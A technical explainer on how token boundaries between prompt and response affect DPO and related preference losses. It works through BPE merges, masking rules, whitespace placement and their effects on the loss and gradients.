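# Token boundaries between prompt and response in preference training: merges, whitespace and duplicated start tokens

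## How text becomes tokens, and what a preference loss compares

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred, and adjust the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that does this by comparing the log-probabilities the model gives to the two responses. The comparison should concern only the responses, since they share the same prompt. But language models work on tokens, and the software that splits text into tokens does so without regard to where the prompt ends and the response begins. A split in the wrong place can mix part of the prompt into the comparison or make the prompt's tokens differ between the two responses.

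### From text to tokens

A token is a short string with an integer ID in a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, turns the text "Hello world" into two IDs, 9906 and 1917. The second stands for " world" with its leading space. Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes the conversion as a pipeline. A normaliser cleans up the text, a pre-tokeniser splits it into chunks, an algorithm turns each chunk into tokens, and a post-processor adds special tokens at the ends.

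Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how the algorithm builds a vocabulary. It starts with a sample of text split into single bytes and counts every pair of neighbouring tokens. It then merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, and adds the token to the vocabulary. For example, if "t" and "he" are the most frequent pair, "the" becomes a token. The algorithm repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches its target size, producing an ordered list of merges. The procedure has no parameters and always gives the same result on the same data, though people call it "learning" a tokeniser.

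To encode a new text, the tokeniser replays that list of merges. As Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, it breaks each chunk into bytes, then goes through the merges in the order they were learned, applying each one wherever its two halves are adjacent. The order matters because merges are never undone, so an early merge can use up a piece that a later one would have needed. Each text therefore has exactly one canonical tokenisation, the sequence the tokeniser produces when it gets the whole text at once. Models train on this sequence, although many others would decode to the same text.

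Merges cannot cross the boundaries between the pre-tokeniser's chunks. Tokenisers traditionally split text at whitespace, placing the cut to the left of the space so that the space stays with the following word. Tokens can then begin with a space but do not end with one, which is why a stray space at the end of a prompt causes trouble. The rules have grown more complicated since GPT-2 introduced a regular expression for splitting text. Liu and colleagues note that the GPT-3.5 version limits numerical tokens to three digits and lets a single punctuation mark join the start of a word, so ".get" can be one token. Splitting at whitespace is not required, and the SuperBPE tokeniser drops the rule in the second stage of its training, which lets it learn tokens such as " by the way".

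Software inserts special tokens by rule to mark structure. The most common is the BOS ("beginning of sequence") token, which should come first in the input to many models. In an example from Hugging Face, the post-processor turns the token IDs 9906 and 1917 into 1, 9906, 1917, 2, where 1 is the BOS token and 2 marks the end. Chat models have additional special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. These are inserted by a chat template, which renders a list of messages as one string. Some templates also insert a BOS token, so the sequence can end up with two if the post-processor then adds another.

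### A tokeniser with one merge

Liu and colleagues use a very small example to show what goes wrong where a prompt meets a response. The tokeniser has two symbols, A and B, and one merge, which joins A followed by B into the token AB. A model trains on equal proportions of the strings "AA", "AB" and "BB", whose canonical tokenisations are [A, A], [AB] and [B, B].

In the training text, the response "B" has probability one half given the prompt "A", since two of the three strings begin with A and one of those two continues with B. But encoding "A" and "B" separately and joining the lists gives [A, B], a sequence that never occurs in training because the tokeniser merged every A followed by B into AB. A model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore give token B a probability of zero after token A. A preference loss uses the logarithm of this probability, which would be minus infinity.

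The general condition for avoiding this is short. Write $p$ for the prompt text, $r$ for the response text and enc for the tokeniser without its special tokens (otherwise a BOS token would turn up in front of the response as well). The condition is

$$\mathrm{enc}(p + r) = \mathrm{enc}(p) + \mathrm{enc}(r)$$

where the plus sign joins two strings on the left and two lists of tokens on the right. The left side is joint encoding, the canonical tokenisation of the whole text. The right side is separate encoding, which forces a token boundary at the join, the character position where the prompt ends and the response begins. Hayase and colleagues call the failure of this equation the prompt boundary problem. With BPE the equation fails exactly when some merge reaches across the join while the tokeniser processes the whole text. Since no merge is ever undone, the result must then contain a crossing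 token, one that covers characters on both sides, and separate encoding can never produce such a token.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer the name "partial token problem" in *Are you going to finish that?*, partly because a response can also stop in the middle of a token. They count a prompt as affected when the model assigns different probabilities to the two encodings, so a difference in the token lists alone is not enough.

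Considering only the merge procedure, Hayase and colleagues prove that a BPE sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical. When a canonical prompt and a canonical response are joined, the only pair that can be non-canonical is therefore the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response. The rule does not carry over to Unigram and WordPiece, two other tokenisation algorithms, and a pre-tokeniser whose cuts depend on later characters needs separate treatment.

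Real models behave much like the toy. Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B, a small open model, assigned "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after the prompt "Hello wor". After "Hello" alone, it assigned the single token " world" a probability of 0.03, about sixty times as high, although the shorter prompt contains less information. Xu and colleagues measured a larger gap with a Llama 3.2 model of about a billion parameters, using the prompt " natural language processin" and the continuation "g". The full phrase had a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ in its canonical encoding and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the prompt and continuation were encoded separately. In training, " processing" was always one token, so the fragments " process" and "in" are evidence that the next letter is not "g".

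Both examples split a word, which few datasets do on purpose. In English, a prompt that ends with a complete word, followed by a response that begins with a space, usually satisfies the condition because the pre-tokeniser splits the text there. The condition is less likely to hold in other kinds of text. Chinese does not put spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14 to 25 per cent of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia text fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. In code, a closing bracket and the colon after it often form one token.

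Liu and colleagues add that the problem does not arise in models that separate the user's input from the response with special tokens, as chat models typically do. This is right when a special token stands directly at the join, but not every chat format puts one there. In the format that Hugging Face prints, the prompt ends with a special marker followed by the ordinary word "assistant", so the tokeniser treats the characters next to the response as plain text.

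### The preference pair and its log-probabilities

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation, gives the prompt "The sky is" with the chosen response " blue." and the rejected response " green.", each with a leading space. The software also accepts pairs without a separate prompt, such as "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green.", though the manual recommends including one. Without a separate prompt, the data doesn't specify where the prompt ends and the response begins.

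A language model predicts one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of conditional probabilities and its logarithm is a sum. Let $t_1,\dots,t_m$ be the prompt tokens and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ the response tokens. Then

$$\log \pi(r \mid p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(c_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_m,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the model. If " blue." splits into " blue" and ".", its log-probability has two terms: one for " blue" after the prompt, and one for the full stop after the prompt and " blue".

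The model processes prompt and response as one sequence and returns a prediction for every position, including those in the prompt. A response mask marks which tokens' positions belong in the sum. *DPO From Scratch*, a tutorial implementation, shows the usual construction. It encodes the prompt and each response separately, joins the lists, and builds a parallel list of labels, with −100 for every prompt token and the real token ID for every response token. *padded_collate_dpo*, a function in PyTorch's torchtune fine-tuning library, likewise takes input IDs and labels for the chosen and rejected sequences, and its default value for positions to ignore is −100. In the tutorial, the number of −100s is the length of the encoded prompt, so the mask locates the start of the response by counting tokens. It starts at the intended character only if the prompt occupies that many tokens in the full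 sequence.

The mask can leave out a large part of the difference between two encodings. In the "processin" example, the two encodings differ by about 17 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Based on the probabilities that Xu and colleagues report for the separate pieces, about 11 of those nats come from " process" and "in", which belong to the prompt. The other 6 or so come from "g", and a correctly masked score includes only those.

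### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from a familiar goal in reinforcement learning, which is to find a model that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference model, a frozen model that usually is the trained model's own starting point. They show that the reward $R$ of a response can be written in terms of the best model $\pi^{*}$ for that goal:

$$R(p, r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(r \mid p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid p)} + \beta \log Z(p)$$

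Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the goal penalises departures from it, and $Z(p)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is too expensive to compute. The way out is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same $Z(p)$ appears on both sides and the subtraction removes it. The loss follows:

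$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(p,\,r^{+},\,r^{-})\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r^{+}\mid p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^{+}\mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r^{-}\mid p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^{-}\mid p)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $r^{+}$ is the chosen response, $r^{-}$ is the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between two changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, the chosen response's minus the rejected response's. Hugging Face sets $\beta$ to 0.1 by default. Rafailov and colleagues also used 0.1 in most of their experiments,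 but 0.5 for summarisation.

As an invented example, suppose training has raised the chosen response's log-probability from −4.5 to −4.0 and lowered the rejected response's from −5.5 to −6.0. The changes are +0.5 and −0.5, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is 0.1. The loss for this pair is 0.644, slightly below its starting value of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2). Every pair starts at that value because the model and reference are identical at first, which makes the margin zero.

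In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code. The inputs are four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model. They don't include the text or the position where the mask began. Lambert also points out that only the margin enters the loss, so the chosen response can become less likely during training as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster.

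### What a fair comparison requires

For those four numbers to describe only the responses, the chosen and rejected sequences must begin with identical prompt tokens, and scoring must start at the same character in both.

The prompt tokens must be identical for both responses because $Z(p)$ cancels in the derivation only when the responses share a prompt, and the model conditions on a list of tokens. If the same prompt text reaches the model as two different lists, there are two different sums, and the subtraction no longer removes them. The character where scoring starts also matters, because the score is a sum over the tokens the mask includes. If scoring starts slightly early in both sequences, over identical prompt tokens, the extra terms are equal and cancel, but if it starts early in only one, they stay in the margin.

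The one-merge tokeniser can break both requirements at once. With the prompt "A", the chosen response "B" and the rejected response "A", joint encoding gives [AB] for the chosen sequence and [A, A] for the rejected one, so they share no opening token. A mask that skips one token, the length of the encoded prompt, correctly scores the second A in the rejected sequence but leaves nothing to score in the chosen one. A mask that skips no tokens in the chosen sequence scores the prompt's A along with the response's B, because the join between prompt and response falls inside the single token AB.

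Separate encoding gives [A, B] and [A, A]. Both sequences begin with the same token, and scoring starts at the second character in each, so the comparison meets both requirements. However, it still depends on the probability of token B after token A. A model that has learned its training data perfectly gives this a probability of zero, although the probability based on the text is one half.

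## What a misplaced boundary does to the loss and its gradient

A preference loss subtracts one score from another, so an error that changes both scores by the same amount cancels out. An error at the boundary between prompt and response does harm when it changes only one score, or when it changes the tokens before the response in only one sequence.

### When prompt terms cancel

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the DPO margin token by token, summing the log-ratios between the model and the reference over each response's tokens. The formula weights every scored token equally, so a prompt token that the mask fails to exclude counts as much as a response token.

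Suppose that both sequences begin with the same prompt tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ and that the mask starts $j$ tokens too early in both. Each total then contains the extra amount

$$E = \sum_{i=m-j+1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}$$

The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the responses cannot affect $E$. Both totals therefore include the same value of $E$, which cancels in the margin, as does its gradient. Scoring the whole prompt by mistake thus leaves the ordinary DPO loss unchanged. The only exceptions are rounding errors and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and can do so differently for the two sequences.

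This no longer works if the prompt tokens differ. Let $a$ be the list of prompt tokens in the chosen sequence and $b$ the list in the rejected one. If the mask lets them through, the margin contains the additional term

$$\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right]$$

The term is zero at the first step, but its gradient is not, so training makes one tokenisation of the prompt more likely and the other less likely. This change is unrelated to the preference between the responses.

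A correct mask removes this term, but the difference in reward still includes $\beta \log Z(a) - \beta \log Z(b)$, which the DPO loss leaves out. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt, but here the extra amount also depends on the response. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) describes the prompt tokens as a starting state, whose value cancels because both responses start from it. If the prompt is tokenized differently for each response, the starting states differ and their values need not cancel.

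A similar problem arises in *CHiP* (2025), which compares responses one token at a time in models that take images as well as text. After the first few tokens the two responses have different histories, so their normalising terms do not cancel and the formula needs an extra term for the difference. DPO has no such term for the prompt. How much this matters depends on how differently the reference model behaves after the two tokenisations, and the omitted amount would be small if it behaved almost the same after both.

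### One pair scored in four ways

The probabilities in this example are invented. A prompt ends in the letter A, the chosen response begins with B, and the rejected response begins with C. The tokeniser merges A and B into the token AB but has no token AC. At the position of the prompt's last token, the model gives AB a probability of 0.30 and A 0.10. After the token A, it gives C a probability of 0.20 and B only 0.001, because A and B almost never appeared as separate adjacent tokens in its training text.

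Software can score this pair in at least four ways. The first three encode the prompt and response jointly. First, the software can skip as many tokens as the prompt has when encoded alone. AB sits where A would have been, so it is masked, and nothing at the join counts for the chosen response. Second, the software can move the cut back by one token whenever the joint encoding does not start with the prompt's own tokens, which here happens only for the chosen response. Third, it can start scoring both sequences right after their shared prefix, the identical tokens at the start of both. Fourth, it can encode the prompt and response separately and score B and C after the token A.

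| Rule | Scored for chosen | Scored for rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoding, cut at the prompt's own token count | nothing (0) | C (−1.61) | 1.61 |
| Joint encoding, cut moved back for chosen only | AB (−1.20) | C (−1.61) | 0.41 |
| Joint encoding, cut at the shared prefix for both | AB (−1.20) | A and C (−3.91) | 2.71 |
| Separate encoding | B (−6.91) | C (−1.61) | −5.30 |

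Every row uses the same text and model, but the model appears to favour the rejected opening by a factor of about 200 under separate encoding and the chosen opening by a factor of 15 when the cut is at the shared prefix.

These numbers can be judged against the probabilities of the text itself. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines the prompt boundary problem using two possible continuations that start with the same characters. Moving those characters into the prompt should not change the continuations' relative likelihood. In the example, the model can produce the text "AB" as one token, with probability 0.30, or as two, with probability 0.10 × 0.001, for a total of 0.3001. It produces "AC" with probability 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. The ratio is 15 and its logarithm is 2.71, the same as with the cut at the shared prefix.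 Cutting there scores the prompt's last letter on both sides, once inside AB and once as A, but this does not distort the ratio because both texts contain the letter.

Cerebras's published DPO preprocessing code moves the cut back by one token when the prompt's IDs do not match the start of the joint encoding. Applying this to each response separately produces the 0.41 in the table. One token can also be too few. In the "processin" example from Xu and colleagues, joint encoding replaces the prompt's last two tokens with " processing", so skipping as many tokens as the prompt has when encoded alone leaves out " processing" and the token after it. Moving the cut back by one restores only the later token.

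Now suppose that training raises the probability of AB to 0.36 and lowers that of A to 0.08, while the probabilities after A stay the same. The chosen text has become more likely relative to the rejected text. DPO compares the new log-probabilities with the reference model's, which are still the old ones, and the rules register the improvement differently:

| Rule | Difference between the log-ratios | DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
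|---|---|---|
| Cut at the prompt's own token count | 0 | 0.693 |
| Cut moved back for chosen only | 0.18 | 0.684 |
| Cut at the shared prefix for both | 0.41 | 0.673 |
| Separate encoding | 0 | 0.693 |

The 0.18 is the logarithm of 0.36/0.30. The cut at the shared prefix adds 0.22 for the fall in A, which makes the rejected text less likely. The other two rules give zero because neither scores a token whose probability changed.

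Separate encoding can also register a large gain when the probability of the text barely changes. If the probability of B after A rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the gain would be 2.30, although the probability of the text "AB" would only rise from 0.3001 to 0.301. That gain may still be useful, because software normally encodes the prompt alone when the model is in use, so the model may have to produce exactly this B after A. This is one consideration in choosing an encoding.

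### Why the first loss value hides the fault

None of these differences affects the DPO loss at the first step, because the model and the reference are still identical and give the same log-probabilities for the same tokens and mask. Under separate encoding, for example, both give a boundary difference of −5.30, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero. The other three rules also leave zero, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.693, under all four.

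A starting loss of 0.693 therefore confirms that the model and the reference agree, but the loss would be the same if the mask covered the wrong half of the text. A falling loss later in training doesn't rule out a fault either, since the optimiser can widen the margin using whichever tokens the mask includes.

The first loss value does reveal a fault if the model and the reference process different tokens. This can happen when developers compute the reference log-probabilities in advance, which Lambert recommends in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to save memory. Suppose they stored the reference scores under separate encoding, then changed the preprocessing to cut at the shared prefix without recomputing the scores. In the example pair, the model's difference would be 2.71 and the stored one −5.30. If the rest of the response contributes nothing, the margin would be 0.80 at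 $\beta = 0.1$ and the loss would start at 0.371. The starting value also changes if the reference was never a copy of the model, for reasons unrelated to tokens.

### The push on an improbable token

Equal losses can still lead to different updates. For a single pair with margin $M$, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^{+} \mid p) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^{-} \mid p)\right]$$

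The factor $\sigma(-M)$ weights the whole pair. It is one half when the margin is zero and larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. Since the weight is the same for every token in the pair, differences between tokens come from the expression in brackets.

To predict a token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. Write $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$, $\pi(k)$ for its probability and $c$ for the token that actually comes next in the response. Then

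$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(c)}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k = c] - \pi(k)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=c]$ is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others. The push on that token's own logit is $1 - \pi(c)$. It is 0.999 for B after A in the example and 0.70 for AB. For a token the model already considers almost certain, it is close to zero.

Vieira and colleagues give an example in which moving one space changes this number from near 0 to near 1. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the" with the token " one" with probability 0.98. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" without its space is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model's most likely continuation begins "ills of the world". The push on the proverb's next token grows about fiftyfold, from 0.02 to almost 1. The change is much smaller when the normal token was already unlikely. In the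 "Hello wor" example from Hayase and colleagues, the push rises from 0.97 to 0.9995. A misplaced boundary therefore enlarges the push most where the text was highly predictable.

These figures describe one response at a time. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, the $-\pi(k)$ parts of their gradients cancel, leaving a push of 1 on the chosen token's logit and −1 on the rejected token's, before weighting. Under separate encoding, these pushes fall on B and C. With the cut at the shared prefix, they fall on AB and A, and C gets a further −0.80 at the next position. With the cut at the prompt's own token count, the join contributes only the −0.80 on C. The logits of the other tokens after A rise in proportion to their existing probabilities, so B gets a push of 0.001.

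A full push upwards does not guarantee that the chosen token becomes more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses DPO on single-token responses and finds that the chosen token's probability can fall when the model's output layer represents the chosen and rejected tokens by similar vectors. It can also fall when other tokens' vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's, because those tokens can gain more. This could matter for the cut at the shared prefix, where the competing tokens are often a fragment and a longer token that contains it, such as A and AB. Whether their vectors are similar enough to cause trouble depends on the model.

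In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show how the size of the logit gradient limits the size of the gradient in the rest of the network. The logit gradient's entry for the next token is $1 - \pi(c)$, and its other entries are negative and sum to $-(1 - \pi(c))$. In a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the length of this vector therefore lies between $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}\,(1-\pi(c))$, when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens, and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\pi(c))$, when it is all on one of them. Assuming that no layer stretches or shrinks a gradient beyond fixed limits, they prove that the gradient at every layer stays between two multiples of $1 - \pi(c)$.

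They worked with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rates each one against the group. In DPO, the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-M)$ replaces GRPO's weight on each token, so the same bound holds for each response's tokens under the same assumption. They tested the effects of the imbalance by training a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on logic puzzles. Updating only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the model's probabilities in much the same way as updating all tokens, while updating only tokens above 0.75 gave a clearly different pattern. Reducing the influence of improbable tokens improved performance on the puzzles by up to 46.2 per cent.

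*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) limits this result to training on answers produced by the current model or one close to it. As the answers become more outdated, GRPO's clipping rule removes many of the improbable tokens' contributions, and probable tokens come to dominate the gradient. DPO trains on a fixed dataset but has no clipping rule to remove these contributions. Neither paper measured DPO.

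An improbable token's log-probability can also rise further. AB can gain at most 1.20 nats before its probability reaches 1, whereas B after A can gain up to 6.91. If training raised B's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the margin would grow by 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the pair's weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weight would fall to 0.09. All tokens in the pair share that weight, so the rest of the response would then get less than a fifth of its initial training signal.

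*TAB-PO* (2026), on preference training for structured outputs, notes that DPO puts no lower limit on the probability of any single token in the chosen response. A gain at the boundary can therefore make up for losses elsewhere. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO-trained models with their references and found that a small portion of tokens had very different probabilities, especially when training constrained the model less tightly. If the boundary token is one of them, it could account for much more of the margin than one token among several hundred normally would.

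### Losses without a reference model, and losses that average

Some preference losses do away with the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's log-ratios with the average log-probability of each response's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|r^{+}|}\log \pi_\theta(r^{+}\mid p) - \frac{\beta}{|r^{-}|}\log \pi_\theta(r^{-}\mid p) - \gamma\right)$$

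Here $|r|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Dividing by $|r|$ stops long responses from scoring badly merely because they contain more tokens. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

Without a reference model, the boundary scores don't cancel at the start of training, so the differences of 1.61, 0.41, 2.71 and −5.30 enter the loss from the first step. Suppose each response in the example has 19 further tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, and take $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The initial loss is 1.27 with the cut at the prompt's own token count, 1.28 with the cut moved back, 1.20 with the cut at the shared prefix and 1.73 with separate encoding. The fault now affects the initial loss, but it is still hard to spot because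 a reference-free loss has no known starting value like log 2 to compare against.

Under separate encoding, the fault also changes the pair's weight in SimPO's gradient. This weight is higher when the model gives the rejected response a higher average log-probability than the chosen one. In this example, it is 0.82 with separate encoding and 0.70 with the cut at the shared prefix. Pairs whose chosen response starts with an artificially improbable token therefore get extra weight.

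Averaging also breaks the cancellation of identical prompt terms. Suppose the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one 100, with each token having a log-probability of −1. Both averages are −1, so the difference is zero. If the mask also includes 20 prompt tokens with a total log-probability of −40, the averages become −90/70 and −140/120, or about −1.29 and −1.17. The prompt is identical in both sequences, but it lowers the shorter response's average more because it forms a larger share of that sequence. At $\beta = 2$, the error inside the sigmoid is −0.24. Even if both responses had the same length, the extra tokens would shrink the difference between the averages, since the loss would divide by a larger number.

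Hugging Face's trainer offers a loss that keeps the reference model but divides by the number of tokens the mask includes, so a mask that is wrong by one token changes both the sum and the divisor. The loss still starts at log 2 if the model and reference are identical. Once the model changes, shared prompt tokens that the mask includes affect the loss whenever the responses differ in length.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines two loss terms. The first compares the odds of the two responses, $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the exponential of a response's average log-probability. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response alone, so no rejected-response term can cancel an error in it. In the example with 19 further tokens, the chosen response's average loss is 1.01 when the mask scores AB and 1.30 when it scores B separately.

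The gradient of ORPO's comparison divides each response's contribution by $1-P$, where $P$ is the response's likelihood. The resulting factor, $1/(1-P)$, is close to 1 for unlikely responses and grows as $P$ rises, so it does not enlarge the gradient on an improbable boundary token. Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but this contradicts their formula.

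Meng and colleagues list several other losses in the same notation. IPO replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared distance from a target set by a constant $\tau$. CPO drops the reference model and adds a term for the likelihood of the chosen response.

| Loss | Do identical prompt terms cancel? | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | $\log 2$ |
| IPO | Yes | $1/(4\tau^2)$ |
| CPO | In the comparison, but not in the added likelihood term | Depends on the data |
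| SimPO | Only if the responses are equally long, and the difference still shrinks | Depends on the data |
| ORPO | No | Depends on the data |

The values for DPO and IPO assume that the model starts as a copy of its reference.

### Random faults and faults that follow the label

Over a whole dataset, the fault's effect depends on whether it occurs equally often in chosen and rejected responses. If it does, and is otherwise unrelated to the label, the unwanted gradients from chosen and rejected responses cancel on average at the start of DPO training, when all pairs have the same weight. They make each update noisier without pushing the model in a consistent direction. The cancellation becomes less exact later, as the pairs' weights diverge.

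A boundary fault adds an unrelated term to a pair's score but leaves the label correct. Hugging Face's "robust" version of the DPO loss does not correct this, because it is meant for datasets in which some preferences are reversed at random, and its setting is the probability of a reversal.

A fault that appears mainly on one side is worse because the unwanted gradients add up. Over 10,000 pairs, contributions of equal size and random sign typically sum to about 100 times a single one, because the sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. If they all have the same sign, they sum to 10,000 times a single one. More data therefore reduces the relative effect of random faults but not of consistent ones.

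The structure of many preference datasets could produce such a pattern. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the chosen responses came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. He does not report a boundary fault in either dataset. But if two generators tend to open their answers with different characters, and only one of those characters merges with the end of the prompt, the fault will occur mostly in the chosen responses or mostly in the rejected ones.

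If every chosen answer starts with a line break and no rejected one does, DPO will teach the model to start with line breaks under any encoding, because the difference is in the text itself. A tokenisation fault adds a signal that is not in the text. When the merge changes the prompt's last token only in chosen sequences, that token marks the sequence as chosen before the response begins.

The model can then lower its loss without learning what makes one answer better. It can make typical answers more likely after one tokenisation of the prompt and less likely after the other, regardless of their content. Because the probabilities after each prompt must add up to 1, it can do this only by shifting probability between typical answers and unusual ones. Training margins would grow as if the model had learned the preference. In use, the software encodes a given prompt in only one way, so the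 model can no longer rely on the difference between tokenisations.

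## Preparing the text at the join: spaces, newlines and merges

The people who build a preference dataset decide which characters belong to the prompt and which to the response before any software tokenizes the text. The full string "The sky is blue." looks the same whether the space at the join belongs to the prompt or the response. But where the space goes can change the tokens, and therefore the comparison between the two responses in a preference pair.

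### Where the space belongs

If every space had its own token, English text would need nearly twice as many tokens. Willison describes keeping the space with the following word as a much more efficient way to encode full sentences on his weblog. A word at the start of a text therefore has a different token ID from the same word after a space. In Hugging Face's example, GPT-2 encodes "Hello world" as 15496, 995 and " Hello world", with a leading space, as 18435, 995.

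The example pair in Hugging Face's DPO manual leaves the space on the responses. Moving it to the prompt changes the pieces as follows:

| Prompt | Response | Separate encoding | Joint encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sky is" | " blue." | "The", " sky", " is", " blue", "." | the same |
| "The sky is " | "blue." | "The", " sky", " is", " ", "blue", "." | "The", " sky", " is", " blue", "." |

The first division is safe because both encodings agree. In the second, the space is its own token when the prompt is encoded alone, but joint encoding merges it into " blue". *Token healing*, a page in the manual for Guidance, a library for controlling model output, shows the same effect with GPT-2 token IDs. GPT-2 encodes "This is a " as 1212, 318, 257, 220, where 220 is the trailing space, and "fine day." as 38125, 1110, 13. When it encodes the whole sentence, a single token for " fine" replaces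 220 and 38125.

In a preference pair, a trailing space in the prompt can exclude from the score the only word that differs between the responses. The prompt "The sky is " has four tokens, including the trailing space. A mask that skips the first four tokens of the joint encoding also skips " blue" in the chosen sequence and " green" in the rejected one, so only the full stops are scored. Separate encoding keeps "blue" and "green" in the score, but each then follows a lone space, a combination that is very rare in the model's training data.

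*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the same choice in multiple-choice exams, where the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the software compares the model's probabilities for the option letters. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. All 15 models in the study scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains were only 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, but they changed which model ranked first. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, one 72-billion-parameter model gained more than 11 points. Adding five solved examples that used the same answer token to the prompt did not eliminate the difference for Llama 3.1 8B. The study involved no training, and published evaluations still follow both conventions, but its results support keeping the space at the start of the response.

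Digits are an exception. When the options had numbers instead of letters, both conventions gave identical results, because Llama 3.1 encodes " 1" as two tokens, a space and "1". This split comes from the pre-tokeniser's rule, shared with GPT-4, which lets a space join the letters after it but not digits. GPT-2's older rule lets a space join either. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a Rust version of OpenAI's tokeniser, lists these rules for several model families.

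A trailing space can therefore change the prompt's tokens for only one response in a pair. For example, the prompt "The answer is " might have the responses "42" and "forty-two". Llama 3's tokenizer keeps the space as a separate token before "42", so the prompt's four tokens are unchanged. But it merges the space with "forty" in the second response, so the two sequences no longer share the same prompt tokens. If the space is moved to the start of each response, both sequences begin with the three tokens of "The answer is", and scoring starts at the space in each.

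Comparing tokens can fail to reveal a doubled space at the join. If the prompt ends with a space and the response begins with one, encoding them separately gives the same tokens as encoding them together, because the splitting rule leaves the last space of a run for the next word. The text still contains a stray space, and DPO trains the model to continue after it.

### Spaces that the tokeniser adds

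Some tokenisers insert a space that is not in the text. The best-known case is Llama-2, whose tokeniser uses Google's SentencePiece library. *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) describes the problem this causes when encoding a fragment that should continue an earlier text. The tokeniser puts a space in front of every string, including the fragment. Removing the first token doesn't solve the problem, because the space sometimes has its own token and sometimes shares one with the first word. The author searched the vocabulary for an entry that would never merge with the space and chose a globe emoji, which is a single token, 31494.

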